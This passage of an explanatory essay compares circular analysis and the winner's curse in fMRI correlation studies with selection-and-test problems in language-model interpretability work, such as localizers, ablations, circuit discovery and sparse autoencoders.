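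That comparison probably understates the bias. Journals mostly published significant correlations, and in such small samples a correlation well below 0.5 often could not reach significance, so the published independent correlations were also too high. Lieberman and his co-authors argued instead that the independent correlations were too low, because choosing voxels that respond consistently to a task favours voxels that differ little between people. They estimated that this lowered the correlations by about 0.13. To test this, Vul and colleagues compared the independent correlations with others from regions chosen purely by anatomy, which would not have the problem, and found no significant difference.

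The only direct test they knew of was a reanalysis by Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford. Using different scanning runs for selection and measurement reduced a circular correlation from about 0.81 to about 0.56, and the share of variance explained from 66% to 31%. The drop of about 0.25 was twice the suggested 0.12, but one case isn't enough to tell how large the bias usually was.

### Why the size matters

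Lieberman said that researchers mostly wanted to know where in the brain a relationship occurs, and that even very small effects can be important. He cited a large trial that researchers stopped early because aspirin prevented so many deaths from heart attacks, although the treatment explained less than 1% of the variance in outcomes.

But a trial with a placebo group lets researchers attribute even a small difference to the drug, whereas a correlation across people may have other causes. Vul and colleagues point out that anxious people may drink more coffee or breathe faster, both of which affect the fMRI signal. This could easily produce a correlation of 0.1 that reveals little about anxiety, but a correlation of 0.96 would be much harder to explain this way.

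Lindquist and Gelman made a related objection to searching only for correlations that differ from zero. So many things affect blood flow that, with enough people, most of the brain would probably pass even a corrected test. A map of every voxel with a non-zero correlation would then show little about which parts matter.

They proposed estimating all the correlations together in a multilevel model. The measured correlation at voxel i varies around its true value ρᵢ with a known amount of error, and the true values come from a mixture of two distributions:

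ρᵢ ~ (1 − λ)g₀ + λg₁

Here g₀ is concentrated at zero, g₁ is wider and allows larger correlations, and λ is the share of voxels that belong to g₁. The model estimates λ from the data and pulls each voxel's estimate towards the others, most strongly where the measurement is least certain.

In a simplified version, suppose the true correlations follow a single normal distribution with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and one voxel has a measured correlation of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.2. The measurement gets a weight of 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2, so the estimate is 0.1 + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.24. Lindquist and Gelman acknowledged that a realistic model would be harder to build, because neighbouring voxels are correlated in both their noise and their true effects.

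### Small samples and the winner's curse

In *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, Yarkoni (2009) agreed that the correlations were inflated, perhaps by even more than Vul and colleagues thought, but mainly blamed small samples. In his example, a researcher chooses ten regions by anatomy, so the selection isn't circular, and tests each in 20 people at p < 0.005. The true correlation is 0.4 in every region. With 20 people, a correlation must reach 0.6 to be significant, so every significant result is too high. In Yarkoni's simulation, the significant correlations averaged 0.69, and each region had only a 13% chance of reaching significance.

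Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the highest bidder for an item of uncertain value has often overestimated its worth. Here the winners are the results that pass the threshold, and smaller samples require higher correlations to pass.

The table is for a true correlation of 0.3 and a two-sided threshold of p < 0.001. The average for 20 people is from Yarkoni's simulations, and the other figures are approximate calculations.

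| People | Lowest significant correlation | Chance of a significant result | Average significant correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | Under 1% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 2% | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 12% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 40% | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | Over 99% | 0.30 |

Real studies showed the same pattern. Yarkoni describes one with 14 people that found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate during a memory task. A follow-up with 53 people found a correlation of −0.28. He knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation of 0.8.

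Low power can also make the brain look more specialized than it is. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.3 with activity in half the brain. Researchers studying 20 people would probably detect only one or two small areas, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.80, and conclude that the trait depends strongly on those areas, even though the true relationship is weak and widespread.

Low power and circular analysis are compatible explanations, although Yarkoni presented low power as an alternative. Both inflate correlations when researchers report only the results that pass a threshold. Vul and colleagues compared circular analysis to the file-drawer problem, in which researchers publish their significant results and leave the others unpublished. A whole-brain search selects results in the same way within a single study, and can leave out tens of thousands of them. In the survey by Vul and colleagues,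 studies with larger samples tended to report smaller correlations, whether their analyses were circular or independent.

Measuring the effect in new data removes the bias from choosing voxels, even in a small study, but if researchers then publish only the significant measurements, the winner's curse returns. A larger sample reduces both problems and also makes real effects easier to detect, which new data alone can't do. Yarkoni calculated that a study needs 60 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at p < 0.001.

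### What the two sides could agree on

In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010), Kriegeskorte and four colleagues also set out what they could all accept. The colleagues included Vul and two of the commentators, Nichols and Lindquist, but not Lieberman or Yarkoni.

They agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that nobody should draw statistical conclusions from them. They also agreed that a whole-brain search is valid if it controls the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate. This settled both disputed questions in principle.

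They still disagreed about how much effort researchers should put into measuring the size of effects. Nichols thought that few researchers could afford to scan one group to locate an effect and another to measure it, so most had to choose between the two aims. Vul thought that finding a non-zero effect was not enough for most purposes, because most regions probably have some connection with most tasks. Poldrack thought that measuring size could be useful but doubted that anyone knew how large an effect had to be to matter. The group also did not agree on how to calculate the power of a brain-imaging study.

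### What larger samples found

Later work supports Yarkoni's picture of weak, widespread effects. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* simulated two possibilities, strong correlations in a few places and weak ones across much of the brain. Data from the Human Connectome Project, a large collection of brain scans, looked much more like the second. When correlations were weak and widespread, samples of 20 to 30 people had extremely low power and gave very different results from one another.

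The Transmitter's *Power shortages dim results of many neuroimaging studies* describes a survey of open imaging data in which the median study had about 23 people. The team that ran the survey concluded that finding reproducible links between brain scans and behaviour requires thousands. This suggests that the typical correlation is about 0.1 or smaller, since detecting a correlation of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 780 people at p < 0.05 and 1,700 at p < 0.001. With 23 people, a correlation below 0.41 isn't significant even at p < 0.05, so if the true correlation were 0.1, every significant positive result would be at least four times the true value.

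Some individual studies find somewhat larger values. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.28 between activity in preselected regions and some measures of empathy and of understanding other people's thoughts, and no significant correlation with other measures. The p-values imply a sample of about 120 people, in which a correlation must reach about 0.18 to be significant. The winner's curse may therefore have inflated these figures too, but they are still far below the values that started the dispute.

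Researchers can often predict a trait better by combining signals from many regions than by using one. *The functional neurobiology of negative affective traits across regions, networks, signatures* tested such a combination on people whose data had not been used to build it. Removing any single region or network barely affected the prediction, lowering the correlation by at most 0.03. It is still uncertain how many people this approach needs. In 2023, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues replied in *Nature* to a paper whose title included the claim that such studies "can be replicable with moderate sample sizes".

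## Selecting a network's heads, units and circuits and testing them on the same prompts

Researchers need thousands of volunteers to find reliable links between brain scans and behaviour. Language model researchers can generate ten thousand prompts in a few minutes, so selecting and testing on the same data should do less harm, though the benefit is smaller if the prompts are similar to one another.

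### The best of 144 heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Suppose a researcher wants to find the head that matters most for some task. She ablates each head in turn on 50 prompts and records how far the model's preference for the right answer falls. Suppose also that no head has any effect on average, and that each head's measured effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1.

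A head's average over 50 prompts has a standard error of 1/√50, or 0.14. If the heads' scores are independent, the highest of the 144 averages will typically be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, or 0.37. If she reports this figure from the same prompts she used to choose the head, she is reporting noise, and the head will average about zero on new prompts. If she keeps the ten highest-scoring heads, they will average about 0.27 on the original prompts and about zero on new ones.

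With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.01 and the best head averages only about 0.03. A head with a true effect of 0.2, which would have been hard to pick out with 50 prompts, is now 20 standard errors above zero. Network researchers therefore have a good reply to the worry that they will repeat the mistakes of brain imaging. Adding prompts requires computing time rather than more volunteers and scanner hours, and with enough prompts the bias becomes too small to matter, even without splitting the data.

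More prompts don't make a false positive less likely, though. The best head is still about 2.6 standard errors above zero, so the researcher has to correct for having tested all 144 heads.

The reply also assumes that every prompt is new evidence, and prompts from a single template are not. Suppose a head's effect averages zero over all the ways of wording the task but varies between templates with a standard deviation of 0.2. Within a template it varies between prompts as before. With n prompts divided equally among T templates, the variance of the head's average is

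0.2²/T + 1²/n.

With 10,000 prompts from one template, the standard error is 0.2 and the best head averages about 0.53. New prompts from the same template will give almost the same figure, so testing on held-out prompts doesn't reveal the problem. Spreading the 10,000 prompts over 20 templates lowers the best head's average to about 0.12.

The 0.53 is accurate if the researcher claims only that the head matters for that template. Vul made the same point about new scans of the same people.

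### Borrowing the localizer from brain imaging

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used brain researchers' language localizer almost unchanged. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, all from brain-imaging research. They recorded every unit at the output of each transformer block and calculated a t-value for the difference between the two conditions. They defined the top 1% of units as the model's "language network". A Llama model with 8 billion parameters has 32 blocks of 4,096 units, or 131,072 in all, so its language network has about 1,300 units.

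This rule would pick about 1,300 units even in a model where no unit had anything to do with language. Evidence that the chosen units matter for language therefore has to come from the later tests, which used different material. The team ablated the chosen units (set them to zero) in ten models and ran three collections of language tests. Ablating only 0.125% of the units lowered scores considerably (a Cohen's d of 0.8), while ablating as many random units made little difference (0.1). With the top 1% ablated, the five models shown in the paper continued "The quick brown fox" with nonsense. With random units ablated, they still wrote that the fox jumps over a lazy dog, except for one that wrote "lamb" instead of "dog".

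The team also measured how the language units responded to sentences and non-words that had not been used to select them. The units responded most strongly to sentences and most weakly to scrambled non-words, as the brain's language regions do. Random units showed a different pattern.

This study is not circular, but it doesn't show that the units are specific to language. As the team acknowledges, a model without them can't understand its prompt, so it will fail any task given in words.

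*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* applied the method to 67 grammatical patterns, each with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers chose units using 500 of the pairs and used the other 500 to measure how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The table shows the average fall in accuracy over seven models, in percentage points.

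| Units ablated | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1%, set to their average | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The researchers used held-out pairs, so selection on noise can't explain the differences. But the size of the difference depended heavily on how many units were ablated. At 0.5%, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy more than five times as much as ablating random ones, while at 5% random units did nearly as much damage. The models also differed widely. Gemma lost 20.91 points when its top 1% of units were ablated, and DeepSeek lost 0.76.

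For each pattern, the units chosen on one half of the pairs overlapped with those chosen on the other half by 63% to 95%. But patterns with more overlap did not show larger ablation effects, so a unit can respond reliably to a contrast without affecting the output much. Both halves also came from the same automatically generated collection, so their overlap does not rule out the template problem. The researchers therefore repeated the selection on three other collections, including some with more natural sentences, and found more overlap than expected by chance.

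Localizers for reasoning have done worse. AlKhamissi and colleagues tried one for demanding mental work and found signs of specialized units in only three of the ten models. With one for theory of mind (reasoning about what other people believe), they found such signs in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* then tested both localizers on 11 language models and 5 models that also take images. The researchers ablated the top 1% of units, the 1% with the lowest activation or a random 1%, and tested the models on separate benchmarks.

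Across the benchmarks, ablating the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating the others. On a set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units did the most damage. Ablating units from the arithmetic localizer also hurt performance on theory-of-mind questions more than ablating units from the theory-of-mind localizer did.

Part of the reason may be that the theory-of-mind localizer uses so few items. It compares 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about outdated photographs. If a unit's true difference between the conditions were half a standard deviation, its t-value would average about 5.5 with 240 items per condition, as in the language localizer, but about 1.1 with 10. Among 131,072 units with no true difference, about 1,300 would score above 2.5 by chance. The selected 1% could therefore be mostly noise, in which case the held-out benchmark results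 were correct.

Ten stories per condition are enough to locate the corresponding regions in a brain, where researchers can restrict the search to clusters of neighbouring voxels.

### Units whose loss harms everything

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, raised a different objection to the language localizer. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing these activations less precisely can ruin a model. If the localizer tends to select these outliers, setting them to zero would damage the model's other abilities along with its language.

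A rough calculation shows how much one outlier could matter. Setting units to zero moves a layer's activation vector by the square root of the sum of their squared activations, so zeroing one unit with 20 times the usual activation moves the vector as far as zeroing 400 ordinary units. In a layer of 4,096 units, 1% is 41 units. If one of those 41 were such an outlier, ablating them would move the vector more than three times as far as if all were ordinary.

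The syntactic-agreement study tested whether its method selects outliers just because they are large or variable. The researchers took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical" and ran the selection separately on two halves of the data. If the method picked outliers regardless of the labels, the same units would have appeared both times. The overlap was 1.03%, close to the roughly 1% expected by chance. This is expected, because a large activation alone doesn't produce a high t-value.

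But an outlier may also respond to a real difference between the conditions. It would then belong in the selected set, even though removing it could harm everything the network does.

In another check in the same study, the researchers replaced a noun or verb with an unrelated word and left the grammar intact. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. The units for different kinds of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23%, so the researchers concluded that the agreement units respond mainly to grammar. However, the agreement units overlapped even less, by 6% to 8%, with the units for other grammatical patterns. Some of the agreement units may respond to anything odd in a sentence.

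Testing the model on unrelated tasks shows more directly whether removing the units harms everything. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this with 46 tasks spanning language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task, they used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affected the answer and selected the top 0.1%. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from an altered version of the prompt and tested the model on the other 45 tasks.

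| Source of the ablated neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| All tasks | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Neurons that matter to every task would have lowered the values in both columns, so such outliers can't explain these results. The within-domain averages include some closely related tasks, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, which makes the gap look larger than it would with more distinct tasks.

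These results are much better than those of the contrast localizers for social and mathematical tasks, but it is unclear why. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by their activation. They also used a smaller share of neurons and mostly larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

### What an audit of 17 models found

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested several claims that language models resemble brains. They used 17 models from five families and tested every selection on data that had not been used to make it.

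One claim was that single neurons respond to particular concepts, which the team measured with d′, a statistic similar to Cohen's d. In a representative model, the most selective neurons had a d′ of about 6 on the data used to choose them and about 2 on new data. About two thirds of their apparent selectivity therefore came from choosing and measuring them on the same data. For several concepts, the d′ on new data was lower than the d′ for made-up concepts.

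Testing on held-out sentences does not correct for the choice of ranking method, which is itself a selection. The team also looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English, ablated them and measured the damage on held-out sentences. When they ranked neurons by estimated effect on the model's predictions, ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons by how strongly they fired, each language showed a significant effect in seven of nine models.

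The search for neurons that respond to numbers had a similar problem. Ranking neurons by their linear correlation with the number found only those whose activation rose or fell steadily as the number increased. A ranking that allowed for other shapes also found neurons in every model whose activation peaked at a middle value. Testing the first group on new data would have confirmed that their activation rose or fell steadily, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the models had no other kind of number neuron.

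### Circuits on prompts they were not built from

A circuit search scores connections instead of units. Hanna and colleagues estimate the effect of the edge from component u to component v as

effect ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥm.

Here zᵤ is the activation of u on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its activation on the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥm is the gradient of the output metric m with respect to the input of v. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every edge in the model. A gradient at a single point can be misleading, so the team calculated it at several points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

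They used 500 examples per task and ranked the edges by the absolute size of their estimated effects. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that had a faithfulness of at least 85%. The circuits contained 0.7% of the model's edges for subject-verb agreement and 3% for a task about coloured objects.

With this rule, the researcher adds edges until the circuit reaches a faithfulness of about 85%, so that figure is not a finding. According to *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), researchers usually apply such a target on held-out prompts. But those prompts then help determine the circuit's size, so they are no longer fully held out. The bias is probably small, since the researcher uses the prompts to choose only one number.

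Rai and colleagues avoided this by fixing the circuit size at 5% of the edges. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and another 200 for testing. They tested each circuit on related variants and compared it with the circuit found on each one. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall exceeded the variation from resampling the test prompts. The table shows the number of variant pairs, across three models, in which the circuits transferred.

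| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect the boxes task, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. They also make transfer look rarer than it was, since 172 of the 272 individual transfers succeeded. But some failures were large. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on held-out prompts of the same kind, but only 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth object. More held-out prompts about the first object would not have revealed this failure, which is the same template problem as in the example with 144 heads.

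Comparing edges doesn't reveal it reliably either. On the overlap score that Méloux and colleagues used, the median was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, but pairs that transferred one way (0.55) and pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) had almost the same median.

High faithfulness on held-out prompts also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues combined addition and the box task in equal parts and searched for one circuit in a Llama model:

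| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on the box task |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| The box task | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. But it shared 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit and 55% with only the box circuit, so it looks like two mechanisms side by side.

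The team proposes sorting prompts into groups with similar edge scores before searching for circuits. Among the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the resulting circuits clearly separated the two variants in four and partly separated them in a fifth. Circuits from random groups separated them in two. This is only modest evidence for the method, which was not consistently better than random grouping on the other pairs.

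### Whether interventions escape circularity

Ablation, like brain imaging, is open to circular analysis. The researcher changes the network and observes the result, but still measures the effect on a sample of prompts. In the example with 144 heads, the researcher used ablation to choose the best head, and its average effect of 0.37 was noise. Measuring a circuit's faithfulness on the prompts used to score its edges is circular for the same reason, since the edge scores are estimates of ablation effects.

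Ablating units chosen by their activation provides new information, even on the same prompts. The selection measures how a unit responds to its input, while the ablation measures how the output changes without that unit, so a high t-value doesn't guarantee that accuracy will fall.

However, the two measurements are not fully independent. Setting a unit with activation a to zero changes the output by roughly −a × g, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to that unit. If a unit happens to be unusually active on the selection prompts, ablating it there will change the output more, and large changes tend to lower accuracy. Testing on new prompts removes the part of this effect that is due to chance, but not the part due to units whose activations are always large. The random units used for comparison should therefore match the selected ones in layer and typical activation.

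The localizer studies drew their random units from anywhere in the model. A random 0.5% of units may contain few outliers, and a random 5% would contain ten times as many. This could be one reason random ablation became so harmful at 5% in the syntactic-agreement study, though the study did not test this explanation.

Even an unmatched random set is a much better control than none. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) selected the neurons that best predicted whether a sentence was grammatical, in sets as small as 0.01% of the total, and trained probes on them. Probes trained on random sets of the same size also detected grammaticality, although the selected neurons' advantage grew as the sets shrank. Without the random sets, the researchers might have concluded that a few special neurons held the information. The selected neurons stood out more clearly in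 *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), where ablating them changed between 22% and 59% of part-of-speech tags, depending on the type of word, while ablating random neurons changed less than 5%.

Many researchers do keep selection and testing apart:

| Study | Selection | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 240 sentences and 240 non-word strings | Separate language benchmarks | Three random sets of units |
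| *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* | 500 sentence pairs per pattern | The other 500 pairs | Four random sets of units |
| *Evaluating Contrast Localizer* | Short sets of stories or sums | Separate benchmarks | Least active units and 15 random sets |
| Han and colleagues | One task | The other 45 tasks | Neurons from other domains |
| Rai and colleagues | 600 prompts per variant | 200 held-out prompts per variant | The test variant's own circuit |
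| Wu, Zhao and Chen | One part of the data | A separate part | Made-up concepts or random neurons |

These six studies show that the simplest form of circular analysis is easy to avoid. They aren't a random sample of the field, so they can't show how common it is. Harder problems arise when the held-out prompts share a template with the selection prompts, or when the selection and test depend on the same flawed measure.

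### A study of "bias heads"

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, examined a case of a shared measure. Several research teams have tried to find the attention heads responsible for social bias and remove the bias by ablating them. Alam audited one such method, DiffHeads, which works roughly as follows:

1. Ask the model which of two social groups is, for example, more trustworthy.
2. Label the answer "unfair" if it picks a group and "fair" if it declines to.
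3. Score every head separately on the unfair and the fair answers.
4. Ablate the heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones.

Alam applied the method to a Qwen and a Llama model, using 60 questions to choose ten heads in each and 80 different questions to test them. Although the questions were separate, Alam used the same kind of label to choose the heads and to judge the result, a problem Alam calls construct circularity. The rule labelled an answer "unfair" only if it named a group. In 59 of 60 very short answers, the label matched whether the answer named a group. A head that only helps the model to name groups could therefore look like a bias head, and ablating it could appear to reduce bias. A different measure of bias would help, but testing on more questions would not. Alam notes that Yang and colleagues recognized this problem in their 2023 work on bias heads and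 added an independent measure, but later teams did not do the same.

Alam also found a circularity in the score. The score measures how strongly a head's output points in a reference direction, averaged over the answer's tokens. The reference direction comes from those same tokens, so each head helps create the direction it is measured against.

At first, the heads' bias scores seemed to reflect answer length. Alam scored the heads again by comparing long answers with short ones, ignoring fairness, and these scores correlated with the bias scores at −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama. The link was plausible because picking a group takes few words and declining to pick one takes more. Four further correlational checks also supported this explanation.

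Alam then asked the Qwen model the same questions with instructions to answer either briefly or in detail. Length explained only 1% of the variation in scores among the brief answers, while the choice of prompt explained 64% across all the prompt styles. The original correlation arose because the prompts differed in both answer length and score. Only changing the length directly showed that the explanation was wrong.

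Ablating the selected heads did not make either model fairer in any usable test. One ablation seemed to lower the share of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the model's answers in that test were too garbled or unclear to classify, so Alam excluded it.

For comparison, Alam ablated ten random sets of heads in each model, matched by layer to the selected heads. In Qwen, 76% of answers were unfair before ablation, and between 64% and 100% were unfair after ablating a random set, excluding one set that produced too many unclassifiable answers. A researcher who tried only one random set could have gotten any result in that range.

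A null result means little if the method could not have detected an effect. Alam therefore also ablated the heads that scored highly on fair answers but not on unfair ones. Across the two models, 21 answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way, so the test could detect an effect of that size.

Alam's appendix reports that the ten Qwen heads came from an earlier version of the labelling rule and a different reference direction, not from the procedure described in the paper. Repeating the described procedure recovered only three of them, so Alam tested both the original set and the new one. Ablating the original heads changed almost nothing, while ablating the new ones changed eight answers from fair to unfair and none in the other direction (p = 0.008). The claim that ablating these heads has no effect therefore holds only for the original set, and neither result supports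 the claim that ablation reduces bias.

The appendix also reports a verification pass that was meant to be independent but had retained information about the project, so Alam does not count it as independent evidence. Nobody without access to the code has rebuilt the scoring method from its equation.

The labelling rule was also adjusted and scored on the same answers. An early version agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 answers, and on all 100 after Alam adjusted it to fit them. The final version agreed on 87% of a later blind sample of 120 answers from the test data. Some of the drop may have come from harder answers, since the earlier sample included few of the ablated outputs that the rule was later used to label. Alam also supplied all the human labels, so even the blind check relied on the judgement of the person who wrote the rule.

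## Running the method where there should be nothing to find

Alam used random sets of attention heads to judge the selected ones. Researchers can check a whole analysis in a similar way, by running every step on data that lack the effect and counting how often they still find it.

The hard part is finding data that lack the effect but otherwise resemble the data being studied. Random numbers don't have the correlation between neighbouring voxels that makes noise form clusters, and a dead salmon has no pulse or breathing to disturb the signal. An analysis could find nothing in either and still produce false positives in living people.

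### Three million analyses of people at rest

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, used scans of healthy people who lay in the scanner without a task. Their check had five steps:

1. Invent the timing of a task, such as a few seconds of activity followed by a rest.
2. For each person, estimate how closely the signal in each voxel follows that timing.
3. Pick a group of people at random and test whether they "respond" to the task, or pick two groups and test whether they differ.
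4. Correct for the number of tests, with the family-wise error rate set to 5%.
5. Repeat with new groups and count the share of analyses that report at least one active area.

Nobody did the task, so 5% of analyses should give a false positive. The team ran 3 million group analyses with SPM, FSL and AFNI, the three main software packages, and with a permutation test, which shuffles the data. Each error rate came from 1,000 analyses, so a sound method's rate should fall between about 3.6% and 6.4% in 95% of cases.

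When the packages tested each voxel separately, their error rates were below 5%. They failed at clusterwise inference, the method most fMRI researchers use. In this method, the software keeps every voxel that passes an initial threshold and joins neighbouring ones into clusters. It then reports only clusters large enough that noise should produce one in at most 5% of studies. The software calculates this minimum size for each study, so it counts as a proper correction, unlike a fixed minimum of ten voxels.

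The error rate depended heavily on the initial threshold. With p < 0.01, at least half of the analyses could report a false finding, according to NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). With p < 0.001, the rate was much closer to 5% but almost always above it.

The calculation assumes that the correlation between two voxels falls with distance along a Gaussian curve. If voxels 5 mm apart have a correlation of 0.5, the curve gives 0.06 at 10 mm and 0.002 at 15 mm. In real scans the correlation has a much longer tail. If it halved every 5 mm, for example, it would still be 0.25 at 10 mm and 0.125 at 15 mm. This longer tail makes noise form larger clusters than the calculation predicts. A loose initial threshold makes the problem worse, probably because the clusters are broader and their size depends more on voxels that are far apart.

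The software also wrongly assumes that the map is equally smooth everywhere. The permutation test needs neither assumption. It kept the false positive rate to 5% for both voxels and clusters, except in some tests of a single group.

### Whether the method failed or the test did

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, read the same results as support for the standard software. Voxelwise tests had worked, and in their view clusterwise tests failed only with a low initial threshold. They considered this failure well known, because the formulas for cluster size are approximations that hold only at high thresholds. They suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the threshold is probably too low if clusters have more than one peak.

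They repeated the comparison of two groups with one set of scans and a threshold of p < 0.001, and found acceptable error rates. But they used voxels of about 3 mm, close to the size in the original scans, while the 2016 study had resampled the images to 2 mm. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) point out that the results depend heavily on the voxel size used.

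For tests of a single group, Flandin and Friston attributed the excess false positives to the data. The 2016 study had used the same invented task timing for every person, so anything that happened at the same moment in every scan, such as the signal settling down at the start, could look like a response to the task. They noted that the permutation test's false positive rate had also exceeded 5% in these tests, which suggested that the scans contained a real shared pattern.

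The neuroscientist Scott Slotnick objected to using resting scans as null data at all, because a resting brain is active, especially in a set of regions called the default mode network. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, answered that the scans only have to be free of activity that follows the invented timing in the same way across people. Resting activity continues while people do a task, so software for analysing task scans has to handle it as noise.

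They also had evidence that the problem was not limited to resting scans. The noise left over in task scans has the same long-tailed correlation, and so do scans of a phantom, a test object with no brain in it. They also took people who had all done the same real task, split them at random into two groups and compared the groups. The false-positive rates matched those from resting scans. This comparison is probably the best answer to Slotnick, since it uses no resting data.

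Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, tested Flandin and Friston's objection with new designs that had two pretend tasks and longer rests. In one version, every person had a different random order and timing. If shared timing had caused the false positives, they should have become rarer in this version, but if anything they became slightly more common.

Flandin and Friston were partly right about the scans, though. The data came from Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu, and in the Oulu scans even the permutation test gave too many false positives for single groups. The team traced many of these to a large vein along the top of the brain, whose signal happened to correlate with the invented timings. Oulu's voxels had at least twice the volume of those from the other sites, which made them more sensitive to pulse and breathing. Such artefacts cancel out when two groups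 are compared.

The team then removed the artefacts with software that learns to recognize them. For Oulu, they had to retrain it on examples from that site. With this cleaning and a two-sided test, the permutation test kept false positives to 5% at all three sites. FSL's standard method still gave too many on the same cleaned data. Artefacts therefore explain why the permutation test failed for single groups, but they don't fully explain the standard software's excess false positives, even at p < 0.001, where the inflation was much milder than at p < 0.01.

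### How many studies it affected

The original paper seemed to imply that the error affected all 40,000 or so published fMRI studies, and the press repeated the number. Nichols wrote that he regretted it and made a rough estimate from earlier surveys:

| Step | Share kept | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that mention fMRI in the title or abstract | – | 40,000 |
| Contain original data | 80% | 32,000 |
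| Correct for multiple tests | 59% | 18,880 |
| Use clusterwise inference | 79% | 14,915 |
| Use an initial threshold of 0.01 or looser | 24% | 3,579 |

By the same estimate, about 13,000 papers with original data used no correction for multiple comparisons at all, a much larger group. The journal at first declined to publish a correction because it considered the mistake one of interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. The 2018 paper gives a new estimate of about 2,500 out of 23,000 studies. Both estimates are rough and put the share at around one in ten.

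Loose initial thresholds remained common. Yeung found that 270 of the 388 studies in his 2017 sample used clusterwise inference. Of these, 121 used an initial threshold looser than 0.001 and another 21 did not report one. Most FSL users used a threshold of 0.01, the package's default.

A study with this problem can still be right, since a strong effect would survive a better test. Eklund and colleagues suggest being most sceptical of clusters that only just pass, and think that large clusters with p-values far below 0.05 might survive. But their own results show that a low p-value is weak protection. In 18,000 analyses of single groups with FSL, lowering the corrected threshold from 5% to 1% should have removed 80% of the false positives, but it removed about 31%. The assumptions matter most for extreme values, which are also the most convincing.

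### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Network researchers can make null data by replacing a model's learned weights with random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model, which differed in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the network.

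| Version | Weights after the embeddings | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomized | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights | Random, matched in the same way |
| Randomized except embeddings | Random, matched in the same way | Learned |
| Initial | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Learned | New random numbers every time a token appears |

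The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote an explanation for each feature, and the team scored the explanations with fuzzing, in which a model judges which marked tokens activate the feature.

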